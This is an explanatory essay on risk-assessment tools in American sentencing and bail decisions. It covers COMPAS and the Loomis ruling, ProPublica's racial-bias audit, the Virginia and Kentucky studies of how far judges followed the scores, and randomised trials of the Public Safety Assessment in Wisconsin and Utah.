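In 2013 Wisconsin charged Loomis with five counts related to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Prosecutors believed he was the driver. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting, and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account at sentencing.

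The pre-sentence report, a background file for the judge, had a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS is a program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. Northpointe (now Equivant) had designed COMPAS to help corrections departments supervise and treat offenders. The pre-sentence report also contained a caution that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison.

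The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as a reason for the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

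Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and his expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people were from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne answered that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score.

### The court's reasoning

Defendants have a due process right to a sentence based on accurate information. Loomis argued that he could not check his score's accuracy because Northpointe refused to disclose how it weighed his answers. He also objected that COMPAS scored him by the behaviour of a group and took his gender into account.

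Bradley began with earlier cases in which judges had relied on reports that defendants could not see. Loomis, however, had seen the same assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, including 12 previous arrests, and he could have pointed out any mistakes. He could also have argued that other facts about him showed the score was wrong.

Checking the answers catches mistakes in the answers but not in how the formula weighs them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the court never dealt with the fact that Loomis could not see how much each answer counted. If one formula adds a point for every arrest and another adds a point for every four arrests, someone with 12 arrests gets 12 points from the first and 3 from the second. Confirming the number of arrests does not show which formula predicts better.

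Bradley next reasoned that the score had not decided the sentence. Horne had given other reasons, and she concluded that he had given COMPAS "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. But the main evidence that the score made no difference was Horne's own statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and a judge can be sincere but wrong about what influenced him.

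For future cases, the court allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community will often choose prison.

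Bradley also required five warnings in any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
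- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

### Can a judge use the warnings?

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without explanation. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would have given an appeals court something to review, but trial judges would have had even less help than the Supreme Court in working out what to say.

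A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings tell judges to be sceptical but not how much to discount a score. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" cannot tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or ignore it. The comment also cites research on anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have seen, even a poor one. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes much the same criticism.

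Bradley's opinion discussed figures that the court could have included in its warnings but did not. In a California study, COMPAS's general reoffending scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but its violence scale did not. The opinion also discussed an analysis of racial differences in the tool's errors in Florida. Bradley wrote that the court was "not in a position to evaluate" the research, which is a good reason for caution but leaves each trial judge with the same difficulty in evaluating it.

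The best experiment on the Loomis warnings gives little support for adding error rates to them. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) reports showing 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which the researchers knew who had reoffended. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence but not their decisions about bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the people who reoffended. Putting the warnings in plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants that the machine's accuracy was low.

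Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment for correct answers, made people follow the machine's advice less, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth. The participants were not judges and were deciding bail, not sentences, so the result may not apply to sentencing. Still, the Wisconsin court offered no evidence that its warnings would work, and this experiment suggests that a general warning doesn't help people identify which scores are wrong.

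### Walls: the answers and their points

A year later, a Kansas appeals court gave a defendant more information about his score. John Keith Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, for which the normal sentence was probation. He scored as high risk on a questionnaire called the LSI-R, which allowed the judge to have community corrections supervise him instead of court staff. Walls disputed the rating because he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the completed questionnaire but got only a cover page with totals under general headings.

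In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence. It held that both state law and due process entitled the defence to see the questions, the answers and the points for each item. Under Kansas law, the judge could order this kind of supervision only if the LSI-R score was high enough, so the sentence depended on the score.

The contrast with Loomis is narrower than it appears. Loomis already had a list of questions and answers, and the Kansas judges left proprietary material out of their order because Walls had not asked for any. But Walls would be able to see from the points for each item how much each answer had contributed to his score, which Loomis could not find out. If an officer had given Walls points for a drinking problem he did not have, his lawyer could find the mistake and work out whether correcting it would change his risk category.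 The Kansas decision was unpublished, which limits its value as precedent.

### What outsiders learned without the formula

Two months before the Loomis ruling, journalists at ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS that didn't require the formula. As they explain in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They then searched court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. Counting medium and high scores together as "higher risk", they found:

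| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Arrested again | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, arrested again | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. The last row of the table broadly supports Northpointe's argument.

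Both claims can be true because the two groups had different rates of re-arrest. Suppose a tool flags 60% of reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In a group of 100 people where 50 reoffend, it flags 30 of them, along with 20 of the 50 who do not, a false-positive rate of 40%. In a group of 100 where only 30 reoffend, it flags 18 of them, along with 12 of the 70 who do not, a rate of about 17%. Equalizing these rates would make the tool less equal in some other way. Which kind of equality matters most is a moral and legal question. Neither side's figures can correct for the fact that arrests depend partly on whom the police watch.

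*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the racial gap in those rates remained. But the correction makes a higher-risk rating less informative. If the error rates stay the same, about 52% of the people with that rating were arrested again, instead of the 61% that ProPublica reported.

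In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of untrained people who read short descriptions of defendants. Scientific American reports that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, that individual people did slightly worse, and that their pooled answers did slightly better. Route Fifty headlined the comparison *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). A later team replicated the result, then varied the conditions. Participants in the original study had learned after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get that feedback, so the study may overstate how accurate human judgment is.

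Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted about as well as COMPAS. Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which a model based on gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS.

These findings weaken the case for secrecy. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026) reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. If so, an expert could probably have understood the formula quickly under a protective order, the remedy New Jersey judges later used for TrueAllele's far longer code. Bradley does not consider such an order in her opinion. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argue that courts should use published models instead of secret ones. This is convincing for a tool like COMPAS, because a defendant could recalculate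 the score by hand and the court would apparently lose little or no accuracy.

### How accurate are the scores?

A published formula can still predict poorly. The COMPAS audits are now mostly of historical interest, since they used scores from more than a decade ago and the product may have changed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review covers a wider range of tools, most of which still use traditional statistics rather than machine learning. They cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. At those values, a tool ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender roughly two times in three. For tools used in sentencing, another review found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

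This is useful information about a large group but weak evidence about one defendant. Few of the studies report calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. A judge needs to know this to interpret "high risk". In Broward County, ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. In Loomis, the two sides disagreed about how Wisconsin's version handled gender, and the court approved the use of gender, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

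## Virginia and Kentucky: how far judges followed risk scores

Judge Horne said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the COMPAS score. Nobody can test that claim in a single case, but researchers can estimate across thousands of cases how much a score changes judges' decisions. Virginia and Kentucky have good records for this. Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing papers statewide in 2002, and Kentucky attached recommendations to its judges' bail risk scores in 2011. Judges in both states kept the final decision.

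Neither tool was secret, so if judges ignored the scores, it was not because the formula was hidden. Virginia makes its scoring sheet public, as *Assessing Risk* notes, and Kentucky's tool consisted of twelve yes-or-no questions.

### Virginia's tick box

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature wanted to divert 25% of the nonviolent offenders heading for jail or prison. Diversion meant probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter jail term. The state's sentencing commission studied 1,500 past cases and built a points system to identify the people least likely to reoffend. Being under 30 added more to an offender's risk score (13 points) than five or more earlier spells in custody (nine points).

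The tool covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no violent record. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points and, if the total is below a cutoff, ticks "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. A judge who disregards the recommendation does not have to explain why.

People with the tick have lower scores, and many would have received lighter sentences anyway. To account for this, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just above and below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Someone one point below the cutoff is much like someone one point above it, but only the first person gets the tick. If sentences change abruptly at that point, the tick is the likely cause. The method would fail if officials adjusted the points to get certain people under the cutoff,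 so Stevenson and Doleac looked for sudden changes in age, race or criminal record there and found none.

People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) published a revised version under the same title. In its *Online Appendix* (2023), the difference in length is again about 23%, or 1.75 months when the average sentence was 10.7 months. The true difference could plausibly be anything from about five days to more than three months.

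So the tick influenced borderline cases. But this comparison cannot show what happened to people far from the cutoff. It also cannot show whether judges became more lenient towards people with the tick or harsher towards people without it.

### No fall in incarceration

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect using differences-in-differences, the method from the study of the Manne seminars. They compared offenders the tool covered with offenders it did not, before and after July 2002. If the only change had been that judges became more lenient towards people with the tick, incarceration should have fallen among covered offenders relative to the others.

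Incarceration did not fall. The estimate in the published version's appendix is a rise of 1 percentage point, which is not statistically significant, and the data make a fall of more than about 1 point unlikely. The working paper also found no change in average sentence length, but the later estimate is a rise of about 4%, on the edge of statistical significance. One simulation in the appendix suggests that incarceration would have fallen by about 19 points if judges had kept every low-risk offender out of custody.

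Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as advice too. In the working paper, sentences became about 10% longer for the fifth of offenders with the highest predicted risk and about 7% shorter for the fifth with the lowest. The state had introduced the tool only to reduce punishment, and the sheet contained no instruction to be harsher towards people who scored above the cutoff.

Giving more of the prison beds to higher-risk people could still have reduced crime, but the researchers found no good evidence that it did. In the published version, the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. (The working paper had reported a rise of about 1 point that was statistically significant.)

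The tool's weak predictions may be part of the explanation. Its AUC was 0.58, and random guessing would score 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine-learning model with more information about each offender, and it reached only 0.59. They think most risk tools have higher AUCs because they cover a wider mix of people, some of whom are easy to tell apart.

The before-and-after comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool, and their similar trends before 2002 support this. A more difficult problem is that judges did not make these decisions alone. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the lawyers had already agreed on, and the score was available while they bargained. The study measures how courts responded to the score but cannot separate the judge's part from the prosecutor's.

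### Why judges departed from the score

According to the working paper, judges diverted 44% of people with the tick and 16% of those without it. The published appendix compares people with the same score, the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines and the same judge. Sentences for offenders under 23 were about 23% shorter than those for older offenders. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's, and unemployed people's were about 7% shorter than employed people's.

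The leniency towards young people is striking because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* points out that youth can count both for and against a defendant. A risk score reflects the fact that a 20-year-old is more likely than a 45-year-old to commit another crime, but not the law's traditional view that young people are less to blame for what they do.

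Adopting the tool still raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In the working paper's simulation, the rise would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score. Alternative simulations in the published appendix give a rise of between 8 and 16 points.

Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges were pursuing a different aim, and that earlier researchers may have mistaken this for bad prediction. This is plausible, but sentencing records do not contain judges' motives. A judge who wrongly believed that most young offenders would soon stop committing crimes would sentence the same way.

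Judges also showed little sign of catching the tool's mistakes. If they had been catching them, they should have been more lenient towards people whom a second, independent model rated as safer than the official score did. The working paper tested this with a model the researchers built and found no evidence of such leniency. However, that model used much the same kind of data as the official score, so it could not have accounted for something a judge learned in the courtroom, such as that the defendant had just started treatment.

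The score's influence on sentences faded over time. The difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk offenders in the early years, but 35–40% by 2017. They may have decided the tool was not useful, or the effect of the attention and training that came with its launch may have worn off.

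### Kentucky: new advice on an old score

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. Bail hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level. It also recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which a defendant has to post to get out of jail.

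Stevenson was the first to study the reform. A policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its starting level within a couple of years. The recommendation was to release all of these defendants without money bail, but the median judge did so for only 37% of them. These figures show that compliance was low, though they are less useful for measuring the law's effect, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that effect from the effects of other changes in the same period.

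Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, asked the narrower question of whether the recommendation had an effect apart from the information in the score. Kentucky was a good place to test this because judges could already see each defendant's risk level before the law took effect, and the state calculated that level in the same way from March 2011 to July 2013.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) sets out the scoring table, which runs from 0 to 24 points. A score of 14 or more is high risk. A defendant would score 14 if she was arrested while another case was pending (7 points), had missed a court date (2), had earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), had no settled local address (2) and could not show a means of support (1). If she could show a means of support, she would score 13, which is moderate risk, and from June 2011 the law would have advised the judge not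 to set money bail.

Judges saw the label "moderate" for people who scored 13 and "high" for people who scored 14, so comparing the two groups after the law would not separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the label. Albright therefore measured the difference at the cutoff before the law, when only the label changed, and subtracted it from the difference afterwards. For example, if 30% of people who scored 13 and 20% of people who scored 14 avoided money bail before the law, and 42% and 20% did afterwards, the difference would have grown from 10 percentage points to 22. The estimated effect of the recommendation would be 12 percentage points, or a 40% increase on the original 30%.

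Albright estimates that lenient bail (meaning no money bail) rose by about 50% across all low- and moderate-risk cases, and by about 40% near the cutoff. These are upper limits on the recommendation's effect, because the law also made judges consider risk levels that some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had already been using the levels, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Decisions there suggested that they had done so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% in marginal cases.

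This is consistent with a 4-point rise in releases because the two studies count different things. Just before the law, judges released 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, so a 50% increase would bring the figure to about 48%. Many of the extra people would have paid their bail and left jail anyway, so the recommendation saved them money but did not change whether they were released.

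### Who takes the blame

When a bail judge releases someone who then commits a crime, newspapers may report it and voters may remember it, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to be too harsh. Albright argues that a recommendation weakens that reason because, in words quoted by McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

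Albright tested this by looking at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors. These defendants were obviously low risk, so judges learned almost nothing new from the score. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that the recommendation affected decisions other than by improving predictions, but Albright observed bail decisions and did not measure blame. Judges may instead have thought they should do what the legislature asked, or welcomed a default in a hearing that lasts a few minutes.

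Virginia's separate risk tool for sex offenders provides some support for the blame explanation. The tool was designed to allow longer sentences, raising the top of the recommended range by up to 300% for people with high scores. But in the 2019 working paper, incarceration for rape fell by 5 percentage points after Virginia adopted the tool, and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told the researchers that they felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score as a second opinion. Stevenson and Doleac called this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in 1980s political attack advertisements.

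In a later paper, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply under the same tool. If the tool protected judges from blame, it should have done so for both rape and sexual assault. One possible reason for the difference is that Virginia also began using the risk score to calculate the basic recommended sentence for sexual assault, but not for rape.

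Immigration detention offers a test in the opposite direction, because in 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement stopped its risk tool from recommending release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that officers' releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. This fits the idea that officials want backing for a lenient choice. But the officers were not judges, and supervisors could overrule them. Albright also notes that the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

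If fear of blame is important, who can remove a judge should matter too. Kentucky's circuit judges face elections, and Virginia's legislature decides whether to reappoint its judges. Stevenson and Doleac contrast them with judges in New Jersey, where the governor appoints them and jail populations fell steeply after a reform that included risk scores. The contrast is only suggestive, because New Jersey overhauled its whole bail system and the fall could have had many causes besides the scores and the way judges are appointed.

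Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing some people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut the total time defendants spent in jail by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and there was no statistically significant change in new arrests. The programme covered different people from the 2011 recommendations, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it did not depend on judges following advice.

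### Race and poverty

Across Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the nonviolent tool changed racial disparities, but they could not rule out that it lengthened Black defendants' sentences by up to about 12% relative to white defendants'. The published appendix shows that Black offenders still received sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

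The working paper also found that, among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff, the tool's adoption raised Black defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and the length of their sentences by about 17%. Black defendants tended to have higher scores, partly because the sheet at that time counted employment and marital status. These judges were also more likely to be lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards high-scoring Black defendants.

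This result should worry anyone who thinks the remedy is to make judges follow scores more closely, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Only the finding on sentence length was statistically significant by the usual standard, and judges who respond to scores may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The researchers called the result a "red flag" but hesitated to generalise from it, and it does not appear in the abstract of the 2024 version.

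The Intercept (2020) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where a 2019 study found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Racial disparities can also widen even if no judge treats defendants differently by race. If judges in mostly white counties follow lenient recommendations more often than judges elsewhere, white defendants will benefit more overall. Stevenson and Doleac write that such regional differences explained much of the increase in disparities that researchers had found after courts began using pretrial scores.

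Court records cannot show what a judge would have done if the same defendant had been richer or of another race. Experiments with vignettes (short written descriptions of cases) can come closer, because researchers can change one fact and keep the rest the same. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan ran one with practising judges in 2019. As Stevenson and Doleac summarise it, giving judges a risk assessment increased the disparity in sentences between poorer and better-off defendants, possibly because it triggered stereotypes about poor people. The size of the effect in real courts is uncertain, because judges reading vignettes don't face a defendant or answer to voters for their decisions.

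### What judges say about the scores

In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan report on an anonymous survey they sent to all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges in late 2017. Eighty-five replied. About eight in ten thought that sentences for drug and property offenders should take account of the risk of reoffending, but only about half always or almost always considered the tool's results. Roughly a third said they relied mainly on their own experience. One wrote, "I also don't go to psychics," after saying that he or she paid very little attention to the worksheets.

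Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the risk assessment tool and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. Even when a formula is public, judges have to learn what is in it, and Garrett and Monahan found that the state gave them almost no training on the subject.

Some judges who jail low-risk offenders may agree with the score but have nowhere else to send them. About seven in ten judges in the survey rated the local alternatives to custody, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and one said that a first appointment with the local mental health service took thirteen weeks. Three-quarters said more alternatives would change how they sentenced. The sentencing data give this explanation some support, since courts used alternative sentences more where behavioural health services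 were more available.

Garrett and Monahan also examined sentencing records from the 2016 financial year. Courts gave an alternative sentence to 42% of people with low scores and 23% of those with high scores. The share of low-risk offenders who received one ranged from 7% to 85% across individual judges. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match judges' answers to their sentencing decisions. Nearly half of the judges did not reply, and they may have been the ones who cared least about the tool.

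Six in ten of the judges thought that more low-risk offenders would receive alternative sentences if judges had to give written reasons for refusing one, but two-thirds opposed such a rule.

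## Bail decisions in Wisconsin, Utah and one large city: whether overriding the score helped

Judges in Virginia and Kentucky often departed from their risk scores, but the records don't show how often they were right to. A judge who overrides a score may know something the formula leaves out, or may be making a mistake. Researchers have come closer to telling these two cases apart through randomised trials of one bail tool in Wisconsin and Utah, and a study of a large city where bail judges get their cases more or less at random.

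### The Public Safety Assessment

Both trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges for the first bail decision after an arrest. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, created it in 2013. The formula is public, and the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets it out.

The tool uses a defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, such as past convictions. It does not use race or gender. Juvenile records don't count either, according to the Utah courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). The PSA uses these facts to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of an arrest for violent crime.

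The judge also gets a recommendation based on the scores. Each place writes its own rules for making these recommendations, depending on its resources and how much risk it will accept. The APPR initiative, which supports courts using the tool, tells them to develop these rules locally (*How the PSA Works*). Two people with identical scores could therefore be recommended for release in one county and cash bail in another.

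### What nobody observes

To know whether an override was right, you would need to know what would have happened if the judge had followed the advice. Court records later show whether a released defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again, but nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

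The outcomes of released defendants may not show how often detained defendants with the same score would have been arrested if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, a judge releases 80 of them, and 20 of those 80, or a quarter, are arrested again. The share of the 20 detained defendants who would have been arrested could be much higher than a quarter if the judge detained the ones who had threatened a witness, but it could be a quarter or less if the judge detained the ones who looked nervous.

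The same problem affected the PSA's development. APPR reports that the foundation assembled 1.5 million cases, but researchers could use only about half of them because in the others the defendant had been detained or the data were incomplete. The formula is therefore based on people whom earlier judges chose to release.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomised trial avoids part of the problem. In a hypothetical trial, defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the score for only one group. The judge releases 750 people from each group. Of those released, 150 are arrested in the group without scores, compared with 130 in the group with scores.

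Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge correctly released 20 more of them with the score, the judge must also have wrongly held 20 fewer. The judge also wrongly released 20 fewer people, so the score prevented 40 errors. The trial shows this difference between the groups even though nobody knows the total number of errors in either one.

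### Dane County, Wisconsin

In Dane County, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to impose cash bail or accept a "signature bond", which requires no payment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers could see the PSA in a randomly chosen half of these hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who refer to the commissioners as judges, analysed 1,891 first arrests from interim data covering about 40% of the cases enrolled in the experiment.

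| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
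| Total agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

When judges did not see the PSA's recommendation, their decisions still matched it in about 70% of cases. Showing it to them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. They imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, but followed the PSA somewhat more closely in deciding when to impose it. Judges who saw a recommendation for cash bail imposed it 52% of the time, compared with 43% when they did not see it, and a recommendation for a signature bond reduced their use of cash bail from 15% to 11%.

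Judges made errors at about the same rate with the PSA as without it. The researchers counted a decision as an error if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested, or imposed cash bail on someone who would have done neither. They also looked at cases where the judge went against the PSA's advice, and found no sign that judges were especially good at choosing when to do so.

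The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the researchers could estimate how it would have done. When the judge and the PSA agree, they make the same errors, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. Judges gave a signature bond against the PSA's advice in 195 cases, and the records contain those outcomes. In another 89 cases, judges imposed cash bail against its advice. Nobody knows what those defendants would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had.

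Even with this uncertainty, the PSA would have produced more false positives (unnecessary cash bail) than the judges. Whether it was worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judges did better than the PSA if one unnecessary cash bail is at least about a third as bad as one signature bond that leads to a violent arrest. For missed court dates, they did better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as one signature bond that leads to a missed date. Below these thresholds, it was unclear from the data which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any value the researchers tried.

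The comparison puts the PSA at a disadvantage because the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. Most people in the trial did not miss court or get arrested, and only 5% were arrested for a violent crime, so choosing cash bail more often will usually mean choosing it unnecessarily more often. A tool that recommended a signature bond for everyone could do quite well by this measure. The result is good evidence against automatically following Dane County's version of the recommendation, but weaker evidence that judges can rank defendants by risk better than the scores do.

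The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judges and produced more false positives. Much stronger models have since replaced Llama 3, so the test is weak evidence about current ones.

### Why crime did not fall in Dane County

The trial's final report covers more cases and what happened to defendants afterwards. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise it for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people with an arrest score of 5, 58% were given a signature bond without the PSA and 45% with it. Most of the difference was because more people were given cash bail of $500 or less when the PSA was used.

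Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group were arrested for a new crime while their case was open, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or their measures of racial fairness, so they detected neither harm from the PSA nor any of the improvements the county hoped for.

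Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not classify people well in Dane County. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

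If bail rarely changes behaviour, that would explain why crime did not fall, but not why judges got no better at identifying the people who would be arrested, because Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure does not depend on whether bail works. Weak scores are a more likely reason judges did not improve. Their decisions also changed little, which may have contributed by limiting how much they could improve.

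### Utah: harsher judges, same tool

A second trial tested the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from a written file, without a hearing. They read the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, which ran a paragraph or two, and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a random selection of defendants, the file also included the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests.

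In Dane County the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions, but in Utah the judges' decisions were much harsher. The PSA recommended release in about two-thirds of the Utah cases. Judges imposed cash bail in about 80% of those cases when they could not see the PSA, and in about 72% when they could. As a share of all cases, these disagreements fell from 52.7% to 46.1%. Agreement between the judge and the PSA rose from about 42% to 48%, an increase similar to Dane County's.

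The two trials suggest that an override rate is a poor measure of how much judges trust a tool. Utah's judges disagreed with the PSA far more often than Dane County's did, but Utah's judges disagreed even more often when they had not seen the score. Much of the disagreement arose because local habits differed from the local rules for turning scores into recommendations.

Re-arrests over the next two years offer some clues about who was right. Among defendants whose judges did not see the PSA, the rates were:

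| | Judge released | Judge imposed cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| PSA did not recommend release | 17.4% | 23.1% |

Re-arrests were more common where the PSA advised against release, whatever the judge did. For any given PSA recommendation, they were also more common where the judge imposed cash bail, which suggests that the judges had noticed signs of risk not reflected in the recommendation. But cash bail can itself affect re-arrests, for example by keeping someone in jail for part of the two years, so we cannot tell from the table how well the judges predicted re-arrests.

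Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know whether bail would change what a defendant does, while a risk score estimates only what the defendant will do if released. They divide defendants into four types: people who would be re-arrested whether or not the judge imposed bail, people who would not be re-arrested in either case, people who would be re-arrested only without bail, and people who would be re-arrested only with it. A judge cannot tell from a high score whether bail would deter the defendant.

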